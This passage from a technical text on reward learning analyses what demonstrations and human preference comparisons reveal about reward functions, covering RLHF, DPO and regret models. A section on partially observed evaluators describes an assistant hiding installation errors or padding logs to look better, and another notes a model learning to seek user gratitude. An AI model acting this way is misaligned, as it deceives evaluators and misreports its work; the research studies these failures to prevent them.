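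Few people could say whether a step is better than no step, so labellers usually compare fragments of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step then raises both returns by the same amount and leaves the labellers' preferences unchanged. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the constant matters whenever episodes can end at different times. In the path example, an extra 0.2 per step made waiting forever better than finishing, because rewards stopped at G. In Knox and colleagues' own grid worlds, learning failed badly until they dealt with this problem. They suspect it is one reason why researchers often force all episodes to have the same length.

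Comparisons of complete episodes leave more undetermined. Shaping changes an episode's return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which cancels if both episodes start from states with the same potential. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons identify the reward up to shaping with one common potential for all starting states, and arbitrary changes to unreachable transitions. If every episode starts in A, the potentials of A and B can both take any value, as they could with a noisy demonstrator, but if some episodes start in B, the two potentials must be equal. Neither this shaping nor the changes to unreachable transitions affect the policy ordering while the environment stays the same.

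Unlike demonstrations, comparisons of complete episodes can reveal successor redistribution, because the labeller sees what happened in each episode. If slipping on a slippery path gave a reward of 10, labellers would prefer episodes with slips, and the learner would learn this from their preferences.

### Rankings and lotteries

A labeller who never makes a mistake gives less information, because their comparisons between outcomes reveal only the order. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 0, 0.8 and 1, and the learner assigns them 0, 0.2 and 1, which ranks them correctly. One action leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability, and another always leads to the middle one. The gamble is worth 0.5 under both rewards, but the sure outcome is worth 0.8 under the true reward and 0.2 under the learned one. An agent that optimises the learned reward therefore takes the gamble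 and gets 0.3 less true reward on average than the sure outcome would give.

Knox and colleagues use a similar example to prove that error-free comparisons may never reveal the optimal policy. A risky action gives a reward of 11 or -10 with equal probability, and a safe one gives 0. Reducing the 11 to 9 makes the safe action best but doesn't change the ranking of the three outcomes.

Comparisons of short fragments can also fail in a deterministic environment. Suppose each wait in A gives a reward of 0.05, so that waiting forever is worth 0.5 and finishing is still better at 0.9. A learned reward of 0.5 per wait ranks all single steps correctly, since waiting earns more than nothing and less than reaching the goal, but it makes waiting forever worth 5. Two-step fragments would expose the error, because the learned reward values two waits at 0.95 and two walks at only 0.9. Knox and colleagues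 show that for every fixed length there is some deterministic environment in which error-free comparisons of that length are not enough.

When fragments of all lengths are compared, what the ranking leaves undetermined depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which one action has reward 1 and another has reward $1+\gamma$. Taking the first action twice ties with taking the second once, which fixes the ratio between the two rewards and leaves only their scale undetermined. In another of their examples, only one step has a nonzero reward, and the ranking shows only that this reward is positive. In every environment, the ranking determines at least the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero. If nothing in the environment is random, a full ranking of episodes is enough to find an optimal policy, since the agent can aim for the top-ranked episode.

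Asking about lotteries recovers the missing information without relying on the labeller's mistakes. The labeller chooses between the middle outcome for sure and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $q$ and the worst otherwise. A labeller who values the worst, middle and best outcomes at 0, 0.8 and 1 is indifferent at $q = 0.8$, which puts the middle outcome at 0.8 on a scale from worst to best. Skalse and colleagues use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that choices between lotteries determine values up to an additive constant and a positive factor. This requires a labeller who weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as the theorem assumes.

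| What people compare | What remains undetermined | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Any fragments, logistic noise | impossible transitions | yes |
| Complete episodes, logistic noise | shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; unreachable transitions | yes |
| Any fragments, no noise | impossible transitions and scale, and often much more | not always if outcomes are random |
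| Complete episodes, no noise | at least shaping as above, scale and unreachable transitions; full extent unknown | not always if outcomes are random |
| Lotteries over complete episodes | shaping as above, scale and unreachable transitions | yes |

The table assumes that the learner knows $\beta$. If it doesn't, the rows with logistic noise also lose the scale.

### How much rests on the noise

Logistic noise helps, as a noisy demonstrator does, because the frequency of mistakes shows the strength of preference. With $\beta = 2$ and true values of 0, 0.8 and 1, the labeller prefers the best outcome to the middle one 60% of the time, and the middle one to the worst 83% of the time. Under the values 0, 0.2 and 1, these figures would be swapped, but the majority answers would be the same, so a learner who sees only those answers cannot distinguish the two sets of values.

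The inference is only as good as its assumption about what causes mistakes. Suppose a labeller gets 10% of comparisons wrong for every pair, regardless of how much the outcomes differ in value. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the logistic model places the middle outcome exactly halfway between the best and worst, whatever its true value. A careful analyst might notice the problem, because the model predicts fewer mistakes between best and worst than between neighbours, while the labeller's error rate is the same for both.

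Other failures cannot be detected from the data. The model assumes that two outcomes are easy to tell apart because one is much better, but there may be another reason. Suppose the labeller picks the best outcome over the middle one 96% of the time because the difference is easy to spot, but picks the middle over the worst only 69% of the time because those two are hard to distinguish. If they also pick the best over the worst 98% of the time, the logistic model fits these answers almost perfectly with values of 0, 0.2 and 1 for the worst, middle and best outcomes. The agent then takes the bad gamble, although the labeller knows that the middle outcome is worth 0.8.

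As with demonstrators, mistakes become too rare to measure when the difference in reward is large. The learner then has to add up smaller differences along a chain of intermediate outcomes, or rely on the model to estimate the large difference.

Asking more people doesn't remove an error that they share. Shi and colleagues study a learner that gets answers from $M$ sources in each of $K$ episodes. Each source's choice probabilities may deviate from an ideal evaluator's by a total of at most $\omega$ over all episodes. Apart from constants and logarithms, their algorithm's total regret grows as $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on $\omega$. In one of their examples, a learner that pools all answers and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and an average deviation of half a percentage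 point, $\omega$ is 50, so the first formula gives 100 and the second gives 5,000.

### Language-model reward models

The most widespread use of comparisons is in training language models. A labeller sees a prompt $x$ and two answers, and picks the better one. The learner fits a reward $r(x,a)$ for answer $a$, usually with $\beta = 1$, since rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing $\beta$. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so any term $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt cancels:

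$$\bigl(r(x,a_2) + c(x)\bigr) - \bigl(r(x,a_1) + c(x)\bigr) = r(x,a_2) - r(x,a_1).$$

The data therefore leave one number undetermined for each prompt. Comparing rewards across prompts is meaningless unless something else fixes these numbers. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) fixes them by requiring the reward to average zero over the reference model's answers to each prompt. Under suitable conditions on the possible rewards, unlimited comparisons then determine the reward of every answer the reference model can produce.

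The free term does no harm in the usual form of training. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage, and the new policy maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The solution is

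$$\pi(a\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,a)/\alpha\bigr)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,a')/\alpha\bigr).$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $\exp(c(x)/\alpha)$, so the policy stays the same. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and $\alpha = 1$, rewards of 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do rewards of 101 and 100.

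Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this freedom to skip the reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,a) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} + \alpha\log Z(x).$$

The last term is hard to compute, because it sums over all possible answers, but it depends only on the prompt. It therefore drops out of the comparison model, which becomes

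$$p = \sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2\mid x)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1\mid x)}\right).$$

A program can now adjust the policy itself until these probabilities match the recorded choices.

Even for one prompt, the learner has to compare the right answers. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses a method that draws both answers from the current policy and favours answers whose reward might be high. In its example, one answer is worth 1 and two are worth 0. If the good answer is missing from the first comparison, the method tends to keep comparing the two poor ones, because both might still be better than the good one and comparing them with each other can't rule this out. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for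 a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward divided by $\alpha$. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the comparison measures the difference that is still uncertain.

### When an answer changes what comes next

The cancellation no longer holds if the agent's choice affects the next state and the agent cares about later rewards. On the path, a labeller who compares the immediate rewards of two actions from the same state cannot detect a bonus of 0.2 added to every action in A. With this bonus, waiting in A forever earns $0.2/0.1 = 2.0$, while finishing from A earns $0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1$. The agent therefore never leaves A, and if it starts in B it goes back to A. Any bonus above 0.1 makes waiting better than finishing.

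Such a bonus is not potential shaping, because later rewards don't cancel it. In a conversation, the prompt includes everything said so far, so each answer affects the prompts that follow. If the reward model happened to score all answers to grateful users highly, a system trained over whole conversations would learn to seek gratitude, even though no comparison favoured it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that developers of several well-known chat systems avoided the problem by treating each turn as a separate task, equivalent to a discount of 0. They call this choice unexplained, since rewards are normally meant to be added up over time. Single-turn comparisons can't determine the right discount either, because the return of one step is just its reward, whatever the discount.

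### Judging by regret instead of reward

So far, we have assumed that the labeller adds up the rewards within each fragment. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. In one example, a walk from A to B and a wait in A both have a total reward of 0, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each equally often. But most people would prefer the walk because it gets closer to the goal. In another example, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't yet been penalised, while a second car avoids a crash but is penalised for a scrape. The standard model predicts a preference for the first car because its total reward is higher.

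Their alternative is that people judge a fragment by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. They call the total shortfall the fragment's regret, which is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed:

$$\text{regret}(\zeta) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t), \qquad p = \sigma\bigl(\text{regret}(\zeta_1) - \text{regret}(\zeta_2)\bigr).$$

Waiting in A has a regret of 0.09 and walking has none, so a labeller prefers walking 71% of the time when the difference in regret inside the brackets is multiplied by $\beta = 10$.

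Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the optimal policies, even if the labeller makes no mistakes and the learner doesn't know the discount. Optimal fragments have zero regret and all others have more, so the top of the ranking shows which actions are optimal. With logistic noise, comparisons of single steps also determine every advantage, because the best action in each state has an advantage of 0, which fixes the additive constant. This is as much as a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals.

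Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching volunteers a delivery game on a 10×10 grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties and bonuses along the way. After playing, each volunteer compared 40 to 50 pairs of short fragments. The final data had 1,812 answers from 50 people. On held-out answers, the average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the standard one, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Both models leave most of the variation unexplained, but part of the loss is unavoidable because no model can score below 0.69 when a volunteer rates two fragments as equally good.

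With samples of about 18 to 90 answers, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than those learned with the standard model. With about 180 or more, both always did. The comparison, if anything, favoured the standard model, since Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data solely to help it. Without those data, the standard model did worse than random actions. However, the volunteers knew the game's rewards and could see the whole map, and it is less clear how well people can recognise optimal behaviour in harder tasks.

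In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues study the case where people judge by regret but the learner uses the standard model. The learner then fits the optimal advantage and uses it as a reward. With perfect data, this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the optimal advantage is the original reward shaped with $\Phi = V^*$.

The problem again comes from the constant that comparisons between equal-length segments leave undetermined. If the learned values on the path are all 0.2 too high and the program stops at G, waiting earns $0.2 - 0.09 = 0.11$ per step, or 1.1 in total, while finishing earns 0.38. In 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that the agent tended never to finish if some loop had a positive total, and tended to finish even when it should have carried on if all loops were negative. This explained 73 of the 75 runs in which using the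 learned values as a reward gave a different result from taking the action with the highest value in each state.

One of their remedies is to take the action with the highest learned value directly, since adding a constant doesn't change which value is highest. This is a mistake if people actually judged by reward. The other remedy is to let the fragments include steps after the episode ends, where everything is worth 0. These steps give the comparisons a fixed reference point under either model. In their tests, this moved the highest value in each state closer to 0 but did not remove all of the error.

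The regret model would also justify treating each turn of a conversation separately, but only if labellers account for an answer's effect on the rest of the conversation. Their comparisons would then reveal the answer's advantage, and the best policy would be to pick the highest-scoring answer at each turn. The prompt-dependent term would also be fixed, because the best answer to every prompt must score 0.

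*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tries to make people's answers fit a preference model, rather than changing the model to fit people. Its interventions leave the volunteers' reward unchanged and influence only how they use it to answer. One experiment displayed each fragment's return or regret next to it, another trained volunteers to follow a particular model, and a third changed only the wording of the question. Besides return and regret, the paper considers a third model, in which people judge a fragment by how much it changed the expected return. This differs from regret when luck plays a part. On a slippery path, an agent that tries to walk and slips ends up in the same place as one that waits, but only the waiting agent made a bad decision.

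Showing people the numbers and training them both brought their preferences into close agreement with either the return or the regret model. Showing the numbers is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward that the learner is trying to find. Training can be used in practice, but when volunteers in a follow-up experiment had to apply their training to a new task, they no longer followed one of the models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause. Rewording the question is the easiest method, but its effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

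### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A labeller who reasons exactly as the model assumes can still mislead the learner if part of the behaviour is hidden. Users of a chat system that searches the web, for instance, rate its answers without seeing the pages it read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what they saw, and compares the expected returns under that belief. If the learner ignores this and the same behaviour always produces the same observation, unlimited data identify, up to a constant, the return that each episode appears to have:

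$$g_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi'} B(\xi' \mid o(\xi))\, g(\xi'),$$

where $o(\xi)$ is what the evaluator sees and $B$ is their belief.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and leaving the system untouched is worth 0. An evaluator who sees a log without errors thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing happened and a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the log at −0.5. Hiding the error therefore raises the apparent return of a failure from −5 to −0.5 without helping the user. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of this incorrect value more precise.

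Lang and colleagues prove that such errors take one of two forms. Suppose that the policy that looks best is truly worse than the optimal one. The evaluator's error must then favor it over the optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the policy more than the optimal one, for example because the policy hides errors. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the policy less than the optimal one, but the behavior that achieves this lowers its true value, as when an assistant fills its log with needless detail to prove that it did the work.

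The proposed remedy is to build the evaluator's beliefs into the model. The comparisons then determine the average true return under each belief, up to a constant. In the example, this average is 0.9 times the value of an untouched system plus 0.1 times the value of a hidden failure. As with successor redistribution, the data determine only an average, so raising the first value by 1 and lowering the second by 9 would fit equally well.

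Other comparisons may resolve the ambiguity, for instance if the evaluator sees some failures and the hidden ones are equally bad. Lang and colleagues show that the ambiguity sometimes disappears but in other cases is large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret. In small experiments, modelling the evaluator's beliefs improved the resulting policies.

The method requires the learner to know those beliefs, and comparisons don't always reveal them. An evaluator who thinks that 10% of clean logs hide a failure worth −5 rates clean logs the same as one who thinks that 5% hide a failure worth −10. If the evaluator knew the agent's policy and the environment perfectly, and reasoned without error, the policy's apparent value would equal its true value, even if the evaluator observed nothing. Lang and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic because the policy keeps changing during training.

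## Checking the ambiguity against the planned use and the policies available

Ambiguity in a learned reward does harm only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in use. For example, if a demonstrator always walks along the path, the data don't determine how bad waiting is. This ambiguity matters when choosing between an agent that dawdles in A and one that sometimes turns back from B, but not when training another agent to walk the path.

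### The test

Skalse and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Let $f(R)$ be the unlimited data that a reward $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be the result of using $R$, such as its set of optimal policies. The data are sufficient for the use if and only if, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

The function $f$ groups rewards by the data they produce, and $g$ groups the same rewards by the result they give. A learner can find the data group that contains the true reward, but the data don't help it choose within that group. The condition requires every data group to lie inside a single result group. If a data group contains rewards with different results, the learner may return one with the wrong result, and more data of the same kind will not help.

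Data from the demonstrator who always walks fail this test for ranking policies, because they also fit the earlier reward with a penalty for waiting, and that reward ranks some policies differently.

Two kinds of data can be compared in the same way. One is at least as informative as the other if each of its groups lies inside a group of the other. This is only a partial order, because two sources may each separate rewards that the other cannot.

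If two rewards produce the same data, no later processing of that data can distinguish them. For example, a Boltzmann-rational policy depends on the reward only through the optimal action values, which successor redistribution leaves unchanged. Neither the policy, nor recordings of it, nor a reward fitted to those recordings can therefore show how the original reward varies with the next state. Using the fitted reward to label a million synthetic comparisons adds no information about the demonstrator's reward.

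### Which data are sufficient for which use

When a reward function is used to find an optimal policy, any optimality-preserving transformation leaves the result unchanged. When it is used to rank policies, only shaping, redistribution and positive scaling do. For entropy-regularised training at a fixed temperature, only shaping and redistribution are safe, because the earlier theorem about entropy-regularised demonstrators also applies to policies produced by training.

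Each use in this list tolerates less ambiguity than the one before, so data that suffice for entropy-regularised training also suffice for the other two uses.

The table applies when there is unlimited data, a correct model of the person with a known noise level, and an unchanging environment in which every state is reachable. An asterisk means that only bounds on the ambiguity are known.

| Data | What remains free | Enough for an optimal policy? | Enough to rank policies? | Enough for entropy-regularised training? |
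|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator, all optimal actions shown | optimality-preserving transformations | yes | no | no |
| Optimal demonstrator, some optimal actions missing | the same, and whether unseen actions tie | no | no | no |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised demonstrator | shaping, redistribution | yes | yes | yes |
| Comparisons of fragments, logistic noise | impossible transitions | yes | yes | yes |
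| Comparisons of complete episodes, logistic noise | shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; impossible transitions | yes | yes | yes |
| Lotteries over complete episodes | the same, and scale | yes | yes | no |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | impossible transitions, scale and often more* | not always | not always | no |
| Error-free comparisons of complete episodes | at least the same as for lotteries* | not always | not always | no |

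Three rows have "yes" throughout because their data leave only shaping and redistribution undetermined. Changing the reward of an impossible transition counts as redistribution. If the learner doesn't know the noise level, these data also leave the reward's scale undetermined, and the last "yes" in each of these rows becomes "no". Lotteries leave the scale undetermined whether or not the learner knows the noise level.

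A lower bound on the ambiguity can be enough to settle an entry. Error-free comparisons never determine the reward's scale, so they cannot be sufficient for entropy-regularised training. The "not always" entries come from the earlier problem with gambles between outcomes. Even in a deterministic environment, where a full ranking of episodes is enough to find an optimal policy, it may not be enough to rank policies, because a policy that chooses at random is a gamble between outcomes.

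### When a second source helps

Combining two data sources leaves only the reward functions that fit both. If one source is at least as informative as the other, adding the other rules out no more reward functions once data are unlimited. For example, demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational agent add nothing to noisy comparisons of complete episodes in the same environment, although they may still help when data are scarce. Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither source is at least as informative as the other, the combination is strictly less ambiguous than either alone.

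On the path, an error-free ranking of fragments shows that reaching the goal has a positive reward and that every other step has a reward of 0, but not how large the positive reward is. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known $\beta$ reveal the advantages of −0.09 and −0.19 but leave the values of A and B open. The ranking and the demonstrations together determine the reward completely. The reward for waiting at A is $-0.09 + V(\text{A}) - 0.9\,V(\text{A})$, and the ranking shows that it is 0, so $V(\text{A})$ is 0.9. The reward for walking from A to B is also 0, so $0.9 - 0.9\,V(\text{B}) = 0$ and $V(\text{B})$ is 1. The reward for reaching G is therefore 1.

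Skalse and colleagues give the example of combining action values with the returns of complete episodes. Redistribution doesn't change action values, and some shaping doesn't change episode returns. A shaping term leaves action values unchanged only if its average is 0 for every action, so $\Phi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$. The largest absolute value of $\Phi$ is then at most $\gamma$ times itself, so $\Phi$ is 0 everywhere. The two sources together therefore determine the reward of every possible transition.

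Such pairs are uncommon. Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources have similar ambiguity in a fixed environment, and consider data from several environments more promising. Cao and colleagues show that observing an entropy-regularised demonstrator under two discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments, can reveal the reward up to a constant. With finite data, however, a formal difference between the sources may not be enough. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct two environments that barely meet the formal condition, and the true reward with its sign reversed still explains both demonstrators almost perfectly.

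Prior knowledge about the reward can reduce the ambiguity, as another data source can. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold if the reward must belong to a smaller set. Suppose an engineer knows that only reaching G has a nonzero reward. If an optimal demonstrator who shows every optimal action always walks, this reward must be positive, and all positive values rank policies the same way. The "no" for ranking policies in the table's first row then becomes a "yes", if the engineer's assumption is true.

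### When the best policy is unavailable

So far, the optimiser could choose any policy and always found the best one. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between three actions whose true rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the learned reward gives them 1, 0 and 0.9. Both rewards rank the same action first, so an exact optimiser loses nothing. But if that action is unavailable, or the optimiser misses it, an agent that maximises the learned reward over the other two takes the worst action and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9.

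Demonstrations by an optimal agent cannot prevent this, because an agent that always takes the best action fits both rewards. This follows the earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate that, in all but the smallest environments, rewards with the same optimal policies can order the other policies differently. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ would have exposed the error, because it would take the action worth 0.9 about 40% of the time and the worthless one 16% of the time, whereas under the learned reward it would take the worthless one more often.

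Two reward functions order all policies the same way exactly when they agree on the best policies in every set of available policies. If they order all policies the same way, they agree on which are best in any set. Conversely, a set can contain just two policies, so agreeing on the best in every set requires ordering every pair the same way. Someone who doesn't know which policies will be available therefore needs the full ordering.

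A limited function class, such as a neural network too small to represent the optimal policy, restricts the available policies in the same way. Suppose the only controllers for the path are one that tosses a coin in A and one that turns back from B one time in four. The earlier reward built from $\Psi$ has the right optimal policy, but it ranks the first controller above the second, even though the first earns about 0.03 less true reward.

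Stopping training early can do harm even if every policy is available. In the three-action example, suppose a learner starts with equal probabilities and adjusts the exponents of a softmax policy along the exact gradient of the learned reward. It first shifts probability away from the action that the learned reward wrongly rates as worthless, so the true expected reward falls from 0.63 to about 0.60 before it starts to rise. Stopping at that low point leaves a worse policy than the initial one, although training to the end would have produced the best policy.

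Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise the test by Skalse and colleagues because it is hard to apply outside simple cases and gives only a yes or no. They describe a use as a choice of $x$ from some set, with a loss $L(r,x)$ if $r$ is the true reward. Given the set $\mathcal{F}$ of rewards that fit the data, they recommend the choice that achieves

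$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{F}} L(r,x).$$

In the three-action example, suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the data show only that one action is at least as good as the other two. If that action is available, taking it has a worst-case loss of 0. If it isn't, either remaining action could be worth 1 and the other 0. Tossing a coin between them then minimises the worst-case loss, which is 0.5. An agent that optimises an arbitrary reward from $\mathcal{F}$ could lose 1.

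This rule is cautious because it assumes nothing about which fitting rewards are more likely. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli propose following the average of the policies that the fitting rewards would produce in the new setting, and show that planning with the average reward of a bounded subset of $\mathcal{F}$ achieves this. If the subset treats the two remaining actions alike, the average reward rates them equally, so both methods avoid a confident choice that the data don't support.

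### Constraints on the demonstrator or the agent

Safety rules often restrict policies by limiting an expected cost, such as how often an agent takes a risky action. If the demonstrator had to obey such a rule, the demonstrations reveal less about the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example in which an entropy-regularised demonstrator with temperature 1 chooses between actions worth 0 and 2, but may take the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit it would take the better action 88% of the time, so under the limit it takes it exactly 75% of the time.

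An unconstrained demonstrator would take the better action 75% of the time if it were worth $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ more than the other. Under the limit, every larger difference produces the same behaviour. A learner who knows about the limit can therefore conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, if the demonstrator is exactly at the limit, the learner can add any non-negative multiple of the limited cost, as well as shaping, to the reward it would infer without the limit.

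A learner who ignores the limit infers a difference of 1.10, which is the true difference of 2 minus a penalty of 0.90 for the restricted action. This reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour only while the limit stays the same. If someone removes the limit, an agent trained on this reward at the same temperature still takes the better action only 75% of the time instead of 88%. A learner who knew about the limit but guessed a difference of 5 would also miss the 88% rate, since its agent would take that action 99% of the time. Ignoring the limit also requires a class of rewards flexible enough to express the penalty.

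The problem does not arise when the demonstrator is noisy and unconstrained and the limit is imposed afterwards, in the same environment. The learned reward then differs from the true one only by shaping and redistribution, which shift the values of all policies equally, so removing some policies leaves the order of the rest unchanged. The problem can still arise if the unconstrained demonstrator is optimal, because the limit may exclude the only policy that the demonstrations show to be good.

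Restricting the form of the reward can offset the ambiguity added by a constraint on the demonstrator. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the demonstrations determine the reward exactly if no nonzero combination of the features equals a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs. A learner that knows the transition law can check this condition.

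The same paper shows that the third row of the table depends on the demonstrator taking every action with nonzero probability. Suppose we replace the demonstrator's entropy bonus with a penalty equal to half the sum of its squared action probabilities. With two actions whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, it takes the better one with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$ if $\Delta$ is below 1, and always takes it otherwise. If the true difference is 2, its behaviour shows only that the difference is at least 1.

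### The scale of the reward

Multiplying a learned reward by a positive number does not affect an exact optimiser, but it changes how an entropy-regularised agent behaves, because the agent trades reward against an entropy bonus whose weight stays fixed. At temperature 1, an agent choosing between two actions whose true rewards differ by 1 takes the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73.1%. If the learned reward is 0.1 times the true one, the probability falls to 52.5%. If it is ten times the true one, the probability exceeds 99.99%.

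A penalty for moving away from a reference model has the same effect in language-model training. If the reward's scale is too small, the model hardly changes, and if it is too large, the penalty no longer limits the damage from errors in the reward. Only the ratio of this scale to the penalty weight $\alpha$ matters, so a developer can correct a wrong scale by adjusting $\alpha$.

The scale of a reward fitted to comparisons depends on how consistent the labellers are. Developers usually set $\beta$ to 1 when fitting the reward, so the learned reward is the true one multiplied by the labellers' actual $\beta$. Suppose a company keeps $\alpha$ at 1 but replaces its labellers with more careful ones who have the same preferences, which raises $\beta$ from 1 to 2. For two answers whose true rewards differ by 1 and which are equally likely under the reference model, the probability of the better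 answer rises from 73% to 88%.

Shaping remains harmless under such penalties. Skalse and colleagues show that it lowers the soft value of every action in a state by $\Phi(s)$, and this shift cancels when the agent turns values into probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper gives a geometric reason that also covers other penalties. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, and shaping terms are perpendicular to the difference between any two policies' weights, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. Shaping also leaves unchanged any penalty that depends only on the policy, so the best trade-off between return and penalty stays the same.

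Skalse and Abate prove that if a method's policy depends continuously on the reward, positive scaling of the reward must sometimes change the policy, unless the method produces the same policy for every reward. If scaling never changed the policy, shrinking any reward towards 0 would leave its policy unchanged, and by continuity that policy would be the one for a reward of 0. All rewards would therefore share that policy. Exact optimisation is unaffected by positive scaling only because its policy can change abruptly where two actions tie.

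Early stopping also makes scale matter, even without a penalty. Let $p$ be the probability of the better of two actions, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds and $\Delta$ the difference in learned reward. A learner that follows the gradient of expected reward in $z$ satisfies

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Delta\,p(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2\,(z + \sinh z) = \Delta\,t$$

if it starts with $p = 0.5$. At time 8, it takes the better action 83% of the time if $\Delta = 1$, but only 55% of the time if $\Delta = 0.1$. Shaping has no effect on this kind of training, because adding a constant to the value of every policy does not change the gradient. In practice the learner estimates the gradient from samples, and shaping can change the errors in those estimates.

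### Whether the full ordering is too strict

When somebody chooses from a fixed shortlist, the ranking of policies outside it doesn't matter. For example, nobody would consider deploying an agent that shuttles between A and B forever, so its rank is irrelevant to the choice. To choose between two controllers, it is enough to know which has the higher expected return, and comparing them directly may reveal this without identifying the rest of the reward.

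The objection is weaker for training, where the optimiser searches a continuous range of policies. Expected return is linear in a policy's weights, so if two rewards order all policies in some small neighbourhood the same way, they order all policies the same way. Ignoring distant policies therefore doesn't relax the requirement. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2022 result that if two rewards order policies differently and neither gives all policies the same value, some change of policy increases one reward and decreases the other.

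An engineer also cannot list in advance the policies the optimiser might select by asking which policies are good under the true reward. The optimiser searches for policies that score highly under the learned reward, so a bad policy becomes a candidate precisely when the learned reward overrates it.

But a difference in ordering can have little effect on the return. Starting from A on the path, an agent that waits 10% of the time earns 0.890, and one that always walks in A but turns back from B 5% of the time earns 0.891. The reward built from $\Psi$ reverses their order, so it fails the ordering test even among policies close to the optimum, but choosing the wrong agent lowers the return by only 0.001. In the three-action example, the same kind of failure lowered it by 0.9. Skalse and Abate's measure of regret considers every pair of policies that the learned reward might rank wrongly. They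 acknowledge that this measure is quite strong and that a more permissive one may be possible.

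## Measuring the regret between rewards that are not equivalent

A learned reward almost never passes an exact test of equivalence, so anyone who wants to use it needs to know how much true reward its errors could lose. The distance between the learned and true reward values is a poor measure of this loss. It can be large even when two rewards rank all policies the same way, as with the path reward $R$ and the reward $100R$, which are 99 apart. The rewards $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are only 0.002 apart, but an agent maximizing the first goes to the goal, while an agent maximizing the second stays away from it.

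Another option is to train a policy on the learned reward and score it with the true one. This is slow, and a bad score can come from either the reward or the training. A good score may hold only in the environment used for the test. Researchers have therefore looked for distances that can be computed directly from the two rewards and still track regret.

### What the distance should guarantee

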